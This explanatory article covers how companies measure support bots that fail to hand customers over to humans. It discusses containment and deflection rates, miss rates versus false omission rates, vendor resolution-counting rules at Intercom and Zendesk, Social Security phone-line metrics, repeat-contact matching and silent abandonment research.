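# Measuring missed escalations when support bots are optimized for deflection

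## What a missed escalation is and why it is hard to see

Many companies use a support bot, a program that converses with customers in text or speech, as the first contact for customer service. The bot answers what it can and transfers the rest to a person. A missed escalation happens when the bot keeps a conversation it should have transferred.

Suppose a customer writes to a parcel company's bot because a package is late. The bot asks for the tracking number, looks it up, and replies that the package is in transit and should arrive on Thursday. It then asks whether the customer needs anything else, but the customer doesn't reply, and the session times out after fifteen minutes. The customer may have only wanted the date and left satisfied. Or the tracking page may have shown the same status for six days because the package was lost, and the customer gave up when only a member of staff could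 have opened a search for it. The company's log is identical in both cases, so if the company scores its bot by how few conversations reach staff, it records a success either way.

### The terms

An escalation, or handover, is the transfer of a conversation from the bot to a human agent. Counting escalations requires a precise rule, and *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into small checking programs, includes a usable one. A reply counts as an escalation if it connects the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, promises that a person will get in touch, or links straight to a live chat with one. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a general help page does not count. Under this rule, a bot that ends every hard conversation with the call center's number has made no escalations, even if half of those customers then call it.

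The containment rate is the share of conversations begun with the bot that end without a human agent. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) explains that businesses judge chatbots by this rate, whereas machine-learning researchers would look at accuracy scores. Most of the team worked on IBM's chatbot platform, which had more than 10,000 business customers. They add that a company can observe containment only once the bot is live.

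Containment concerns a single channel, while deflection concerns the whole support operation, as Gulati (2026) explains in *Containment Rate*. The terms are often used as synonyms, for instance in *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, an article by Calabrio, which sells chatbot-analytics software. The deflection rate is the share of contacts that would have reached a human but did not, because self-service or a bot took them. A chat can therefore be contained without saving a human agent any work. This happens if the parcel customer leaves the chat and rings the call center, or if a customer asks the bot something they would otherwise have looked up on the tracking page. A company can calculate containment from its logs, but to measure deflection it must estimate what customers would have done without the bot. Even so, Calabrio, citing surveys by the software company Salesforce,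 reports that 36% of companies tracked deflection in 2018 and 67% in 2022.

Resolution means the customer's problem is solved. An assumed resolution is a conversation the company counts as solved because the customer stopped replying and did not ask for a human. A verified resolution requires a further check, such as the customer's confirmation or a review by a language model. *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* (Lazzaro, 2026), an article for the bot vendor Ada, describes one such check, in which software tests the bot's answers for accuracy, relevance and safety. Vendors do not agree on the counting rules, and according to Decagon's *What is chatbot containment rate*, strict and loose definitions of "contained" give different rates.

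A missed escalation is a contained conversation that should have gone to a human under a stated standard of need. The definition is incomplete without the standard, and people who work on support bots use several standards that conflict.

### Where containment came from

Containment is older than chatbots and comes from interactive voice response, the automated telephone menus that ask callers to press a key or say a word. The US Postal Service introduced such a system in 1996, and by fiscal year 2020 it was taking more than 90 million calls a year. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) reviews how well the system worked and lists three measures that call centers commonly use: the containment rate, the transfer rate, and the abandonment rate, which is the share of callers who hang up before completing the menu.

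Containment was attractive because it saved money. A human agent spent about seven and a half minutes on a package-tracking call, which cost $5.91 in pay and benefits, while a call that stayed in the menu cost nothing extra. The Postal Service set a target of containing 80% of calls. The containment rate rose from 62% in fiscal year 2018 to 78% in the eight months to May 2021.

The Postal Service counted every call it did not transfer as contained, including calls from people who hung up before they had learned anything. The USPS Office of Inspector General concluded that this overstated the containment rate. Callers ended most of the contained calls, some because they had heard what they wanted and others because they were fed up with the menus. The Postal Service recorded only whether they hung up before or after the closing thank-you message. Nearly four in ten people who answered the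 menu's survey in fiscal year 2020 had not resolved their issue there. The office's *Dialing Up Customer Service at USPS* notes that the survey reached only callers who stayed on the line to the end. The figure therefore probably leaves out many of the worst calls.

A low containment rate can be a good sign. The Postal Service's rate was often below 5% for calls that needed specialists, such as those to its accounting help desk. The inspector general considered this a strength because callers were reaching people more likely to help them. ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted*, a trade article on phone menus, distinguishes transfers the company wants, such as calls about accounts with a fraud flag, from transfers that happen because the menu failed. Neither source measures how many calls that should have reached a human never did.

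### The two-by-two table

Measuring missed escalations requires answering two yes-or-no questions about each conversation, whether it needed a human and whether it reached one. *SCOPE* checks separately whether escalation was warranted and whether the bot's last reply escalated. A conversation passes when the two answers agree.

Suppose a company's bot starts 10,000 conversations. It escalates 3,000 of them, of which 2,000 needed a human. Of the 7,000 it doesn't escalate, 560 also needed one.

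| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Contained | 560 | 6,440 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,560 | 7,440 | 10,000 |

The 560 are the missed escalations. Three rates follow from the table:

- The containment rate is 7,000 ÷ 10,000, or 70%.
- The missed share of contained conversations is 560 ÷ 7,000, or 8%. Statisticians call this the false omission rate.
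- The miss rate is 560 ÷ 2,560, or 22%. Statisticians call this the false-negative rate.

People often confuse the missed share with the miss rate because both count the same 560 conversations, which the bot kept but should have passed to a human. The missed share divides that number by all the conversations the bot kept, while the miss rate divides it by all the conversations in which the customer needed a human. Here the missed share is 8% and the miss rate is 22%. "The bot misses 8% of escalations" could seem to describe either, so a manager who hears it may conclude that 92% of the customers who needed a human reached one, when 78% did.

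The confusion matters because the two rates can move independently. Suppose the company adds a "where is my order" button that brings in 7,000 more conversations, all easy and all contained. Containment rises to 82%, and the missed share falls from 8% to 4% because the same 560 failures are now spread over 14,000 contained conversations. The miss rate is still 22%, because nothing has improved for customers who need a human.

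The missed share and the miss rate can even move in opposite directions. Suppose the company in the original example of 10,000 conversations tunes the bot to keep 1,000 that it used to escalate, 60 of which needed a human. The bot now contains 8,000 conversations and misses 620 escalations, so the missed share drops slightly, to 7.75%, while the miss rate rises to 24%. A dashboard with only containment and the missed share would show two improvements, even though 60 more people failed to reach someone they needed.

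A single agreement score, the share of conversations where need and outcome match, also doesn't show how many escalations a bot misses. The bot in the table scores 84%, from 2,000 warranted escalations and 6,440 conversations it rightly kept. A bot that never escalated anyone would still score 74%, because most customers do not need a human.

Phone menus posed the same problem. *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit* (Peterson and Suhm, 2005), a patent on assessing call centers, gives an invented example in which 55 callers needed a certain specialist team. The menu sent 33 of them there, along with 32 callers who belonged elsewhere. The menu's accuracy can correctly be reported as either 60% of the callers who needed the team (33 of 55) or 51% of the callers it sent there (33 of 65).

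The gap is much larger when the need is rarer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, where the equivalent of an escalation is giving a user at risk the details of a crisis service. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found 6 that contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash had supplied crisis resources in all 6. The study derives an upper bound of 0.5% on the "false-negative rate" from the rule of three (if *n* trials show no failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*), with *n* = 600. But the other 594 conversations contained nothing to miss, so the 0.5% is a bound on the share of all conversations that contain a failure. A bound on the miss rate must use only those 6 conversations, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 39%. Other parts of the study look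 at more cases, drawn from conversations that a language model had flagged, so the evidence on Ash is better than this one calculation, but the 0.5% is still mislabeled. In the table above, dividing by all conversations would give 560 ÷ 10,000, or 5.6%, a third number for the same bot and the same failures.

### Why the misses stay out of sight

No company with a live bot has the numbers for all four cells of the table. Its human agents talk to the 3,000 customers whose conversations reach them, and they learn in the course of their work which ones needed an agent. A third did not. Agents notice these needless handovers because each one takes minutes of their time, and they can report them to whoever runs the bot. Nobody on the staff talks to the other 7,000 customers, so the company's ordinary operations never separate the 560 who needed help from the 6,440 who did not.

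Peterson and Suhm faced a version of this problem when they filed their patent in 2002. Their method compares the choices a caller made in the menu with the "ground truth" of the call, which an analyst takes from the caller's conversation with a human agent. A caller who hangs up in the menu never has that conversation. The inventors saw that a detailed log could partly solve this by showing that someone replayed the same menu several times, received no information and then hung up. That works when the log contains evidence of the failure. The parcel conversation contains no such evidence, because the bot did deliver information and the open question is whether it was useful.

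Machine-learning researchers call the general form of this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so nobody can check what the people in jail would have done. Escalation is roughly like release, because it lets someone observe what happens next. The bot's needless escalations therefore come to light but its missed ones do not, just as a court learns of mistaken releases but not of mistaken detentions.

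The cases that people do see are also a skewed sample. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) finds the same problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recovery that doctors can observe. Scoring a model only on those patients can give a biased estimate of its performance. The bias is extreme for a support bot. Escalated conversations contain no missed escalations by definition, so a company could study all 3,000 of them and learn nothing about the 560.

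Data on escalated conversations alone can't narrow the miss rate much. Suppose the company knows from its agents that 2,000 escalated conversations needed a human. If *x* is the unknown number of missed escalations, the miss rate is *x* ÷ (2,000 + *x*). It could be anywhere from zero, if there were no missed escalations, to 78%, if all 7,000 contained conversations were failures. Every value in that range fits the logs and the agents' reports equally well. Modest differences in the missed share also produce large differences in the miss rate. A missed share of 2% means a miss rate of about 7%, while a missed share of 20% means a miss rate of 41%. To narrow the range, someone has to review contained conversations, and if they pick only the suspicious-looking ones, they have to correct for that choice.

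Customers could supply the missing information by complaining or coming back, but many may not come back to the bot. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults, more than half of whom said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. Both results are statements of intent, and the poll came from a company that sells support bots, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, they make it plausible that a customer whom the bot has failed will not appear in its log again.

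Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the conversations themselves. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 synthetic episodes, 130 of them written so that escalation is the correct action, which makes a missed escalation visible as soon as it happens. The benchmark's main scoring treats a missed escalation as five times as bad as an unnecessary one. On that weighting, the 560 missed escalations in the table would count for nearly three times as much as the 1,000 unnecessary ones, though the company hears only about the unnecessary ones. A live support operation has no such labels and needs another way to decide which customers needed a human.

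### Five standards of need

Five standards are in use or on offer as the reference standard, the judgement or outcome that counts as the truth about whether a human was needed:

- *The customer's silence.* A customer who stopped replying and did not ask for a human did not need one, which is the assumption Lazzaro identifies behind the containment rate.
- *Later behavior.* A conversation needed a human if the customer soon made contact again about the same issue, an outcome that *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) tracks as the "retrial rate" in a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba.
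- *A reviewer's judgement.* A conversation needed a human if a qualified person who reads it says so, much as the domain experts in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) read 747 support interactions for errors of consultation (a broader category than missed escalations).
- *Expected cost.* A conversation needed a human if the likely cost of the bot's being wrong was greater than the cost of a human's time, the comparison at the center of the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) propose in *Act or Escalate?*
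- *The customer's request.* A conversation needed a human if the customer asked for one, even in words the bot failed to understand, a case that Calabrio includes in its list of contained conversations that went badly.

Whether the parcel conversation counts as a missed escalation depends on the standard. If the customer's silence counts as success, the bot did its job. Under the later-behavior standard, the same chat is a missed escalation if the customer calls the call center two days later. A reviewer who noticed that the tracking line had not changed for six days would probably call it a miss without waiting for the phone call. Under the request standard, it is not a miss, because the customer never asked for a person. Under the expected-cost standard, it depends on how likely it was that the package was lost and what losing it would cost.

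The choice of standard also changes the counts in the half of the table that the company can see. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 needless escalations happened because the customer asked for a person. If asking is enough to establish need, those 800 were warranted, and the number of escalated conversations that needed a human rises from 2,000 to 2,800. Even if the number of missed escalations stays at 560, the miss rate falls from 22% to 17% without any change to the bot.

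## The view that an uncomplaining customer was helped

The containment rate treats a customer's silence as success. This view is easy to caricature, but companies have good reasons for holding it.

The main reason is that the rule covers every conversation. A company can apply it to all 10,000 in the running example as soon as they end, at almost no cost, and compare the results from month to month. Most customers don't answer surveys, and a human reviewer needs minutes for each transcript.

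The rule is also usually right, because many requests are simple. People call the US Social Security Administration to check on a benefits claim, replace a Medicare card or ask for a form, and its automated line can handle all of these. Someone who asks when a package will arrive and reads "Thursday" has no reason to write back. In the running example, 6,440 of the 7,000 contained conversations did not need a human, so a company that assumes success is right 92% of the time.

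Defenders add that a customer who needs more help can ask for it. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* explains that callers to Social Security can try to get past the bot by saying "agent". If asking is easy, not asking is some evidence that the customer was satisfied. The bot also frees staff by handling simple requests, so even customers who never use it may wait less.

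Vendors have based prices on this reasoning. Intercom charges for each conversation that its support bot, Fin, resolves. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that this ties the company's revenue to Fin's performance and lets support teams compare the cost of the bot with the cost of staff. It reports that Fin has an average resolution rate of 67% and is used by more than 7,000 teams. A later section discusses whether such prices also discourage handovers.

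### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution in chat or email. Its rules work in four steps:

1. Fin must give an actual answer. A reply to a greeting doesn't count, and neither does a clarifying question that the customer ignores.
2. If the customer then writes something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped", Intercom records a confirmed resolution. A follow-up question or a request for a person means the issue is still open.
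3. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution. When Fin runs inside another company's help-desk software, the waiting period is 24 hours after the last answer, according to the pricing rules for Fin.
4. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if the billing period has ended.

Intercom charges the same for confirmed and assumed resolutions. Even a confirmed resolution may not mean the customer was helped, since people also type "Ok thanks" out of politeness. According to Intercom's help page, a customer who is frustrated with an answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution, which Intercom bills. If Fin detects the frustration, it hands the conversation over by default, and Intercom does not charge.

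One of the rules counts a customer's silence as a resolution even after the customer has asked for a person. A company can set Fin to collect information before a handover. If a customer asks for a person, Fin requests some details and the customer then goes quiet, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This is hard to reconcile with Intercom's promise, on the same page, never to charge when a customer has explicitly asked for a human.

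A conversation also stays resolved when an employee joins it, as long as Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest, a user of the product, objected that staff would be unlikely to write to a customer in the same chat unless the issue still needed solving. The objection seems right as a point about measurement, though some staff messages will be courtesies.

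Intercom also reports a "deflection rate", which is broader than its resolution rate. According to Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, deflected conversations include resolved ones, those in which the customer left before getting an answer, and those in which the customer left after reacting badly to the last answer. This rate is close to the containment rate as defined here, because it includes no estimate of who would otherwise have contacted staff.

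Suppose that, in the running example, 1,200 of the 7,000 contained conversations end with thanks and 5,500 end in silence after an answer. In another 200 the customer leaves before Fin has answered, and in the last 100 the customer complains about the answer and leaves. Fin's deflection rate is then 70% and its resolution rate is 67%. The resolution rate leaves out the last two groups, 300 conversations that went visibly wrong. Even if all 300 needed a human, at least 260 of the 560 missed escalations are still counted as resolutions.

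The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In mid-2026 Intercom stopped counting those in which Fin had no opportunity to answer, including those in which the customer asked for a person before asking anything else. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 250 resolutions, where the change cuts the number of conversations counted as involving Fin from 750 to 500 and so raises the resolution rate from 33% to 50%. Intercom explains that the new rate isolates how well Fin does when it gets a chance to answer, which is a fair thing to measure. But the new rate need not fall if more customers open by asking for a person. The "automation rate", which divides resolutions by all conversations, is 25% under both rules.

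### How Zendesk counts a resolution

Zendesk, which sells help-desk software and bots, doesn't charge on silence alone. On 18 May 2026 it introduced three tiers, which Zendesk defines as follows:

| Tier | What happened | Does Zendesk charge for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The bot helped, for instance by collecting data, and a human agent finished the job | No |
| Contained resolution | The bot answered and the customer didn't follow up, but the conversation did not pass a check by a language model | No |
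| Verified resolution | The bot answered, the customer didn't follow up, and the conversation passed the check | Yes |

After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. The customer takes no part in this, so "verified" means only that the model judged the request resolved.

Zendesk already used both the wait and the check under the pricing it introduced in August 2024. The main change was how it treated conversations that failed the check. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate until May was the number of verified resolutions divided by the number of all conversations, and since then the numerator has also included contained resolutions.

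Suppose the model approves 5,600 of a company's 10,000 conversations and another 800 count as contained. The company's rate rises from 56% under the old formula to 64% under the new one, although the bot, the customers and the bill haven't changed. Zendesk told its customers to expect an increase. It also recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard won't show a jump, but a manager who compares it with an old saved report will see different rates for the same period.

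The day after the new formula took effect, Zendesk (2026) announced that the era of "frustration and deflection" was over and that customers would pay only for confirmed resolutions. Zendesk does bill that way, but the headline rate now includes conversations that its own model did not confirm as resolved. A manager who wants the stricter figure has to look at the verified tier separately. Zendesk explains that administrators can see which tier each conversation received and why, so they can use the contained tier as a list of conversations to read first.

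### The Social Security telephone line

The best public case for automation comes from the Social Security Administration's national 800 number, because the inspector general, the agency's independent watchdog, has audited its figures. In August 2024 the agency moved the line to a new platform and added a bot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). Over the same period, the average speed of answer fell from 27.6 minutes to 15 (Social Security Administration, *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*). The agency has since reported an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, with automation handling 40% of calls, in a statement carried by Newsroom America (*Social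 Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

The inspector general recalculated the published metrics for fiscal 2025 and found them accurate. What they count is another matter.

The Social Security Administration's average speed of answer is the average time callers spend actively waiting on hold. If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the agency offers to call back, and a caller who accepts the first offer is counted as waiting zero minutes. In fiscal 2025, employees handled 23.8 million calls by callback and 9.3 million from callers who stayed on the line. Callers who accepted a callback waited an average of 109 minutes for it, and those who held waited 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Averaging 59 minutes for 28% of callers with zero for the rest gives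 about 17 minutes, which is close to the published figure. The agency's release about the audit nevertheless called the measure "average wait time" (Social Security Administration, 2025).

Service improved during 2025. Between January and September, the average time on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62. It is unclear how much of this was due to automation. Demand had surged early in the year after a change in the law, then subsided. In July the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July.

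Until the agency corrected its method in April 2025, it counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office location counted twice. The inspector general considers the figures accurate from May onward. According to AARP, automation handled 1.6 million calls in September 2025, just over half the yearly average of 2.9 million. The line served only about 10% fewer callers that month than in an average month, so the old method probably inflated the yearly average. Even so, 1.6 million is more than five times the 2024 level.

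The agency's claim to have served 65% more callers depends heavily on automated calls. It counts a caller as served if either an employee or automation handled the call, for a total of 68 million in fiscal 2025. Automation handled 35 million of those, so employees served about 33 million. The same subtraction for fiscal 2024 gives roughly 37.5 million. The 2024 figures came from an older system and the inspector general did not check them, but they suggest that employees served fewer people in 2025 than in 2024. If so, the whole increase consists of callers whom the agency assumes the automated line helped.

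About 25 million calls ended without service because the caller hung up in the queue, missed the callback, never received one or got a busy message. The averages exclude the time these callers waited. MyChesCo's *SSA's Stunning Year-End Shakeup* nonetheless reports the agency's claim that self-service and callbacks "resolved" nearly 90% of calls. Automated calls and callbacks made up about 63% of all calls the line received in fiscal 2025 and 86% of those it served, so the claim is plausible only if it excludes the calls that ended without service.

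Nobody has published a measurement of whether callers whose calls were automated got what they needed. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. Others can leave feedback through a form on the website, which combines feedback about all the agency's channels. The agency told the inspector general that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems, but the audit contains no success rate from those reviews.

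The agency separately counts callers who hang up on the automated system without giving a response or completing a task. There were 3.8 million of them between May and September 2025. This is better than the Postal Service's practice of counting every call it did not transfer as contained, but it doesn't identify callers who asked a question and got a bad answer. AARP made about 25 test calls, an unscientific sample, and on some of them the bot couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. When AARP asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website and invited the caller to hang up if finished. A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that it still cut off some clients when it treated their question as answered. These callers have given a response and haven't reached an employee, so their calls would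 seem to count as handled.

### Silence and giving up

The main objection to this view is that customers who give up don't complain either. Zendesk, criticizing its competitors, gives the example of a customer who asks about the status of a refund and learns only that refunds take five to seven business days. The conversation ends, but the customer still doesn't know whether the company has issued the refund.

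The assumption that an uncomplaining customer was helped is correct for 92% of contained conversations, but it can't be used to measure missed escalations because it sets their number to zero in advance. The company in the running example would estimate a miss rate of 0% when the true rate is 22%, and would still estimate 0% if the bot became twice as bad. If the worse bot also discouraged people from asking for a person, containment would rise.

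Defenders can reply that nobody has to rely on silence alone. Intercom excludes conversations without an answer and those that end in a complaint from its resolution count, and it reverses a resolution when the customer reopens the conversation. These corrections catch failures that show up in the same conversation but miss customers who email or phone instead, a gap that one user raised on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Defenders can also reply that customers could have asked for help and didn't. This is reasonable for customers who understand the bot's answer and can tell that it is wrong, but weaker for the legal-aid clients in AARP's article, some of whom have cognitive problems and don't know what to ask.

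Zendesk doesn't regard a problem as demonstrably solved just because the customer didn't complain. Conversations in its contained tier have gone 72 hours without a complaint or a request for a person, and Zendesk gives up revenue on each of them. Intercom's glossary entry *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which the customer confirms, from "soft" ones, in which the customer just leaves, but Intercom calls both successful and bills for both.

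Neither passing nor failing the check establishes whether the customer needed a human. The model receives only the text, and in the parcel conversation the text looks fine. A later section covers how accurately models make such judgements.

Checking whether silent customers got an answer doesn't affect the argument for shorter queues, which help other callers either way. A support operation might reasonably accept some missed escalations in exchange for shorter waits. To judge whether that tradeoff was worthwhile, the Social Security Administration would need to know how many of its 35 million automated calls came from people who still needed an employee. It has not published that figure.

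## The view that later contacts reveal the failures

A customer whose problem remains unsolved after the chat will often take further action, such as calling, complaining or closing the account. On this view, a company should judge a conversation by what the customer does next.

Unlike silence, a customer's later behavior can show that the bot failed. This evidence comes from outside the transcript, so it can reveal failures even in conversations that look fine.

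Some failures leave traces even if the customer never comes back. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a discussion among Intercom users from August to November 2026, one user raised the case of bots that can issue refunds or cancel subscriptions. Such a bot may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment system never processed it, and the customer leaves happy. The company can catch this by checking every conversation in which the bot claimed to act against its billing records. Complaints and cancellations are harder to interpret, since a customer may cancel months later or for reasons unrelated to the chat. Repeat contacts come sooner, and the customer usually states the problem again.

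### Matching customers across channels

The Intercom discussion began with a question: had anyone compared their email or phone records with Fin's log of resolved conversations? In November a user posted a procedure for doing so:

1. Export the conversations that Fin marked as resolved, with the customer's email address or ID and the time.
2. Export the contacts from every other channel, with the customer's email address or phone number and the time.
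3. Put the identifiers into one format, so that the same customer doesn't appear as two people.
4. Match on the customer and flag any contact on another channel within 72 hours. Run it again with seven days to see how far the number moves.
5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts and tag each one as the same issue or a new one.

Contacts have to be matched by customer because a conversation ID doesn't carry over from chat to phone. The procedure covers only other channels, so a full count would also include customers who start a new chat with the same bot.

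Suppose the company in the running example does all this and finds that customers contacted it again within seven days after 1,750 of the 7,000 contained conversations. Its staff read 200 of these later contacts and decide that 160, or 80%, concern the same issue. Applying that share to all 1,750 gives an estimated 1,400 repeat contacts, a repeat rate of 20%.

The right window for counting repeat contacts depends on the issue. If the parcel bot says on Monday that the package will come on Thursday, the customer has no reason to call before Friday, and a 72-hour window closes too early. A seven-day window would include the call, but a longer window also includes more unrelated contacts and delays the result. Published repeat rates use windows of different lengths, so they are hard to compare.

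Matching also fails for customers the company can't identify. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes to a contact center, using a simulator built on old bank call records. Those records identify the caller for only half of the calls, so the simulator's repeat rates come from that half. If a company matches half of its customers and treats the others as never having returned, a true repeat rate of 20% is measured as 10%. Leaving out the unidentified customers corrects this only if they return about as often as the rest.

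The Intercom discussion shows how people approach the problem, but not how common cross-channel returns are. The user who started it wanted to know whether the rate was closer to 2% or 20%, and nobody could say. That user was considering building a product to address the problem, and another poster was already selling a related one.

One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions a few times and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of these, the customer either hadn't followed Fin's directions or had left, come back through another channel and escalated immediately. Fin's first answer almost always looked good on review, so the company mostly blamed the customers. Someone who judges by later contacts would still count the returning customers as missed escalations, however good Fin's answer was.

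### Subtracting the repeats that humans produce

People also come back after talking to a human. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, found that 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days. Some of those customers may have received a bad answer, and others may have wanted an update or thought of another question.

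Counting every repeat as a missed escalation would therefore blame the bot for contacts that would have happened anyway. In the running example, it would give 1,400 missed escalations alongside the 2,000 warranted handovers, a miss rate of 41% (1,400 of 3,400).

A company can correct for this by subtracting a baseline. Suppose customers came back about the same issue after 14% of comparable conversations that humans handled from the start. The calculation is:

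excess repeats = contained conversations × (repeat rate after the bot − repeat rate after a human)

= 7,000 × (20% − 14%) = 420

Using 420 as the number of missed escalations gives a miss rate of 420 ÷ 2,420, or 17%. The subtraction also removes most of the unrelated contacts that a long window includes, provided they are equally common in both groups. But it adds statistical noise. If the 14% comes from 1,000 human-handled conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 260 to about 580, not counting any error in the matching.

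The harder problem is finding human-handled conversations similar to the ones the bot kept. The 3,000 conversations the bot escalated are easy to find but unsuitable, because they include most of the difficult cases. If 25% of those customers come back, the formula gives 7,000 × (20% − 25%), or minus 350 missed escalations. Comparing conversations about the same issue in the same month is better, but people who chose to phone may still differ from people who chose to chat.

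The company could avoid this by sending a random one in twenty conversations straight to a human. It wouldn't know which of those the bot would have contained, so it would have to compare the whole group with everyone who started with the bot, including the customers the bot escalated. Customers the bot would escalate reach a human in either group, so most of the difference in repeat contacts should come from the conversations it would contain.

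*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* includes a randomized comparison of this kind, though between two bots. In an eight-day test, a new bot raised the share of automated conversations from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Repeat contacts should have risen if the new bot had automated more conversations by keeping customers who needed a human. This is good evidence that the higher automation did not bring a large increase in failures, at least none that surfaced within two days. The test doesn't show how many escalations either bot missed, because it had no group that went straight to humans.

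The same test shows that a raw repeat rate is a poor measure of the bot's mistakes. Experts found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new bot's conversations they reviewed. If those conversations were typical, at least two thirds of the repeat contacts followed conversations in which the experts would have found no error.

### Why the excess differs from a reviewer's count

A reviewer who read all 7,000 contained conversations in the running example would find 560 that needed a human. It is tempting to conclude that the 420 excess repeats are three quarters of those 560. But the two methods count different things, and they may pick out different customers. Here is one breakdown that fits all the totals:

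| Reviewer's judgement | Conversations | Repeats after the bot | Repeats expected after a human | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a human | 560 | 350 | 100 | 250 |
| Did not need a human | 6,440 | 1,050 | 880 | 170 |
| Total | 7,000 | 1,400 | 980 | 420 |

Of the 560 customers who needed a human, 350 came back. The other 210 gave up, solved the problem some other way or took their business elsewhere, so they don't appear in any record of later contacts. Of the 350 who came back, 100 would have done so even after talking to a human, perhaps because a parcel was lost and nobody could find it on the first try. The subtraction removes these 100 from the count, although the reviewer was right that they needed a person.

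The remaining 170 excess repeats come from conversations the reviewer considered fine. These customers may have received a correct answer and called again because they didn't trust it or didn't like it. Whether the bot failed them is debatable. Even if the answer was correct, the company had to serve them twice, and a human might have convinced them the first time.

The excess is the more useful number for staffing because it estimates how much extra work the bot sends back to the company. It is less useful for measuring harm to customers because it can fall when service gets worse. If the bot frustrated 100 of the 350 returning customers so much that they gave up instead, the excess would drop from 420 to 320, which would look like an improvement to a manager who watched only repeat contacts.

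### Silent abandonment

The most detailed research on customers who leave without saying so concerns text queues for human agents. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who types a question while waiting, gives up and leaves without closing the app. When an agent becomes free, the system assigns the customer to that agent, who writes to someone who is no longer there. The timestamps look the same as those of a customer who read the agent's answer and left without a thank-you. As far as the researchers know, all companies count both customers as served.

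Their method begins with these uncertain departures, which are conversations where the customer wrote while waiting but never after an agent joined. At 17 companies, they made up between 3% and 70% of conversations, with an average of 22%. These figures are upper bounds on silent abandonment because some of the customers did get help.

The researchers needed the text of the conversations to separate the two kinds. They read a random sample of 650 uncertain conversations at one US telecommunications company and labeled 308 as abandoned and 342 as served. They then trained several classifiers on features such as word counts, the customer's waiting time and the time the agent spent. They chose a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes of examples. On test data, it correctly classified 85% of the abandoned conversations and 76% of the served ones.

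Uncertain departures made up 24.4% of the company's conversations in May 2017. The classifier labeled 51.8% of them as silent abandonment, or 12.6% of all conversations. Only 5.1% of customers had visibly left the queue by closing the app, so the company saw less than a third of its abandonment.

The 12.6% is probably a little high, because the classifier wrongly flags 24% of served customers as having abandoned. If *p* is the true share of abandonment among the uncertain conversations, the classifier should flag 0.85*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*) of them. Setting this equal to 0.518 gives a *p* of about 46%, close to the 47% in the hand-labeled sample. Silent abandonment is then 11% or 12% of all conversations, still more than twice the rate of visible abandonment.

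These rates don't apply to support bots. The customers were waiting for a human, and the company's conversations involved no bots. Someone who leaves a bot has usually had at least one reply, and may have left because they had what they needed. Phone menus are a closer parallel. Castellanos and colleagues cite an estimate by Carmeli and colleagues (2019) that 17% of customers abandoned a phone menu. Carmeli's team inferred this from how long customers stayed in the menu.

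A channel's design also affects how much a company can learn from its log. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the work, includes companies that don't let customers write while they wait. At these companies, a customer who silently abandons the chat never writes about the problem or answers the agent, so the company can identify the case afterwards without reading any text. Silent abandonment there ranged from 3% to 59%.

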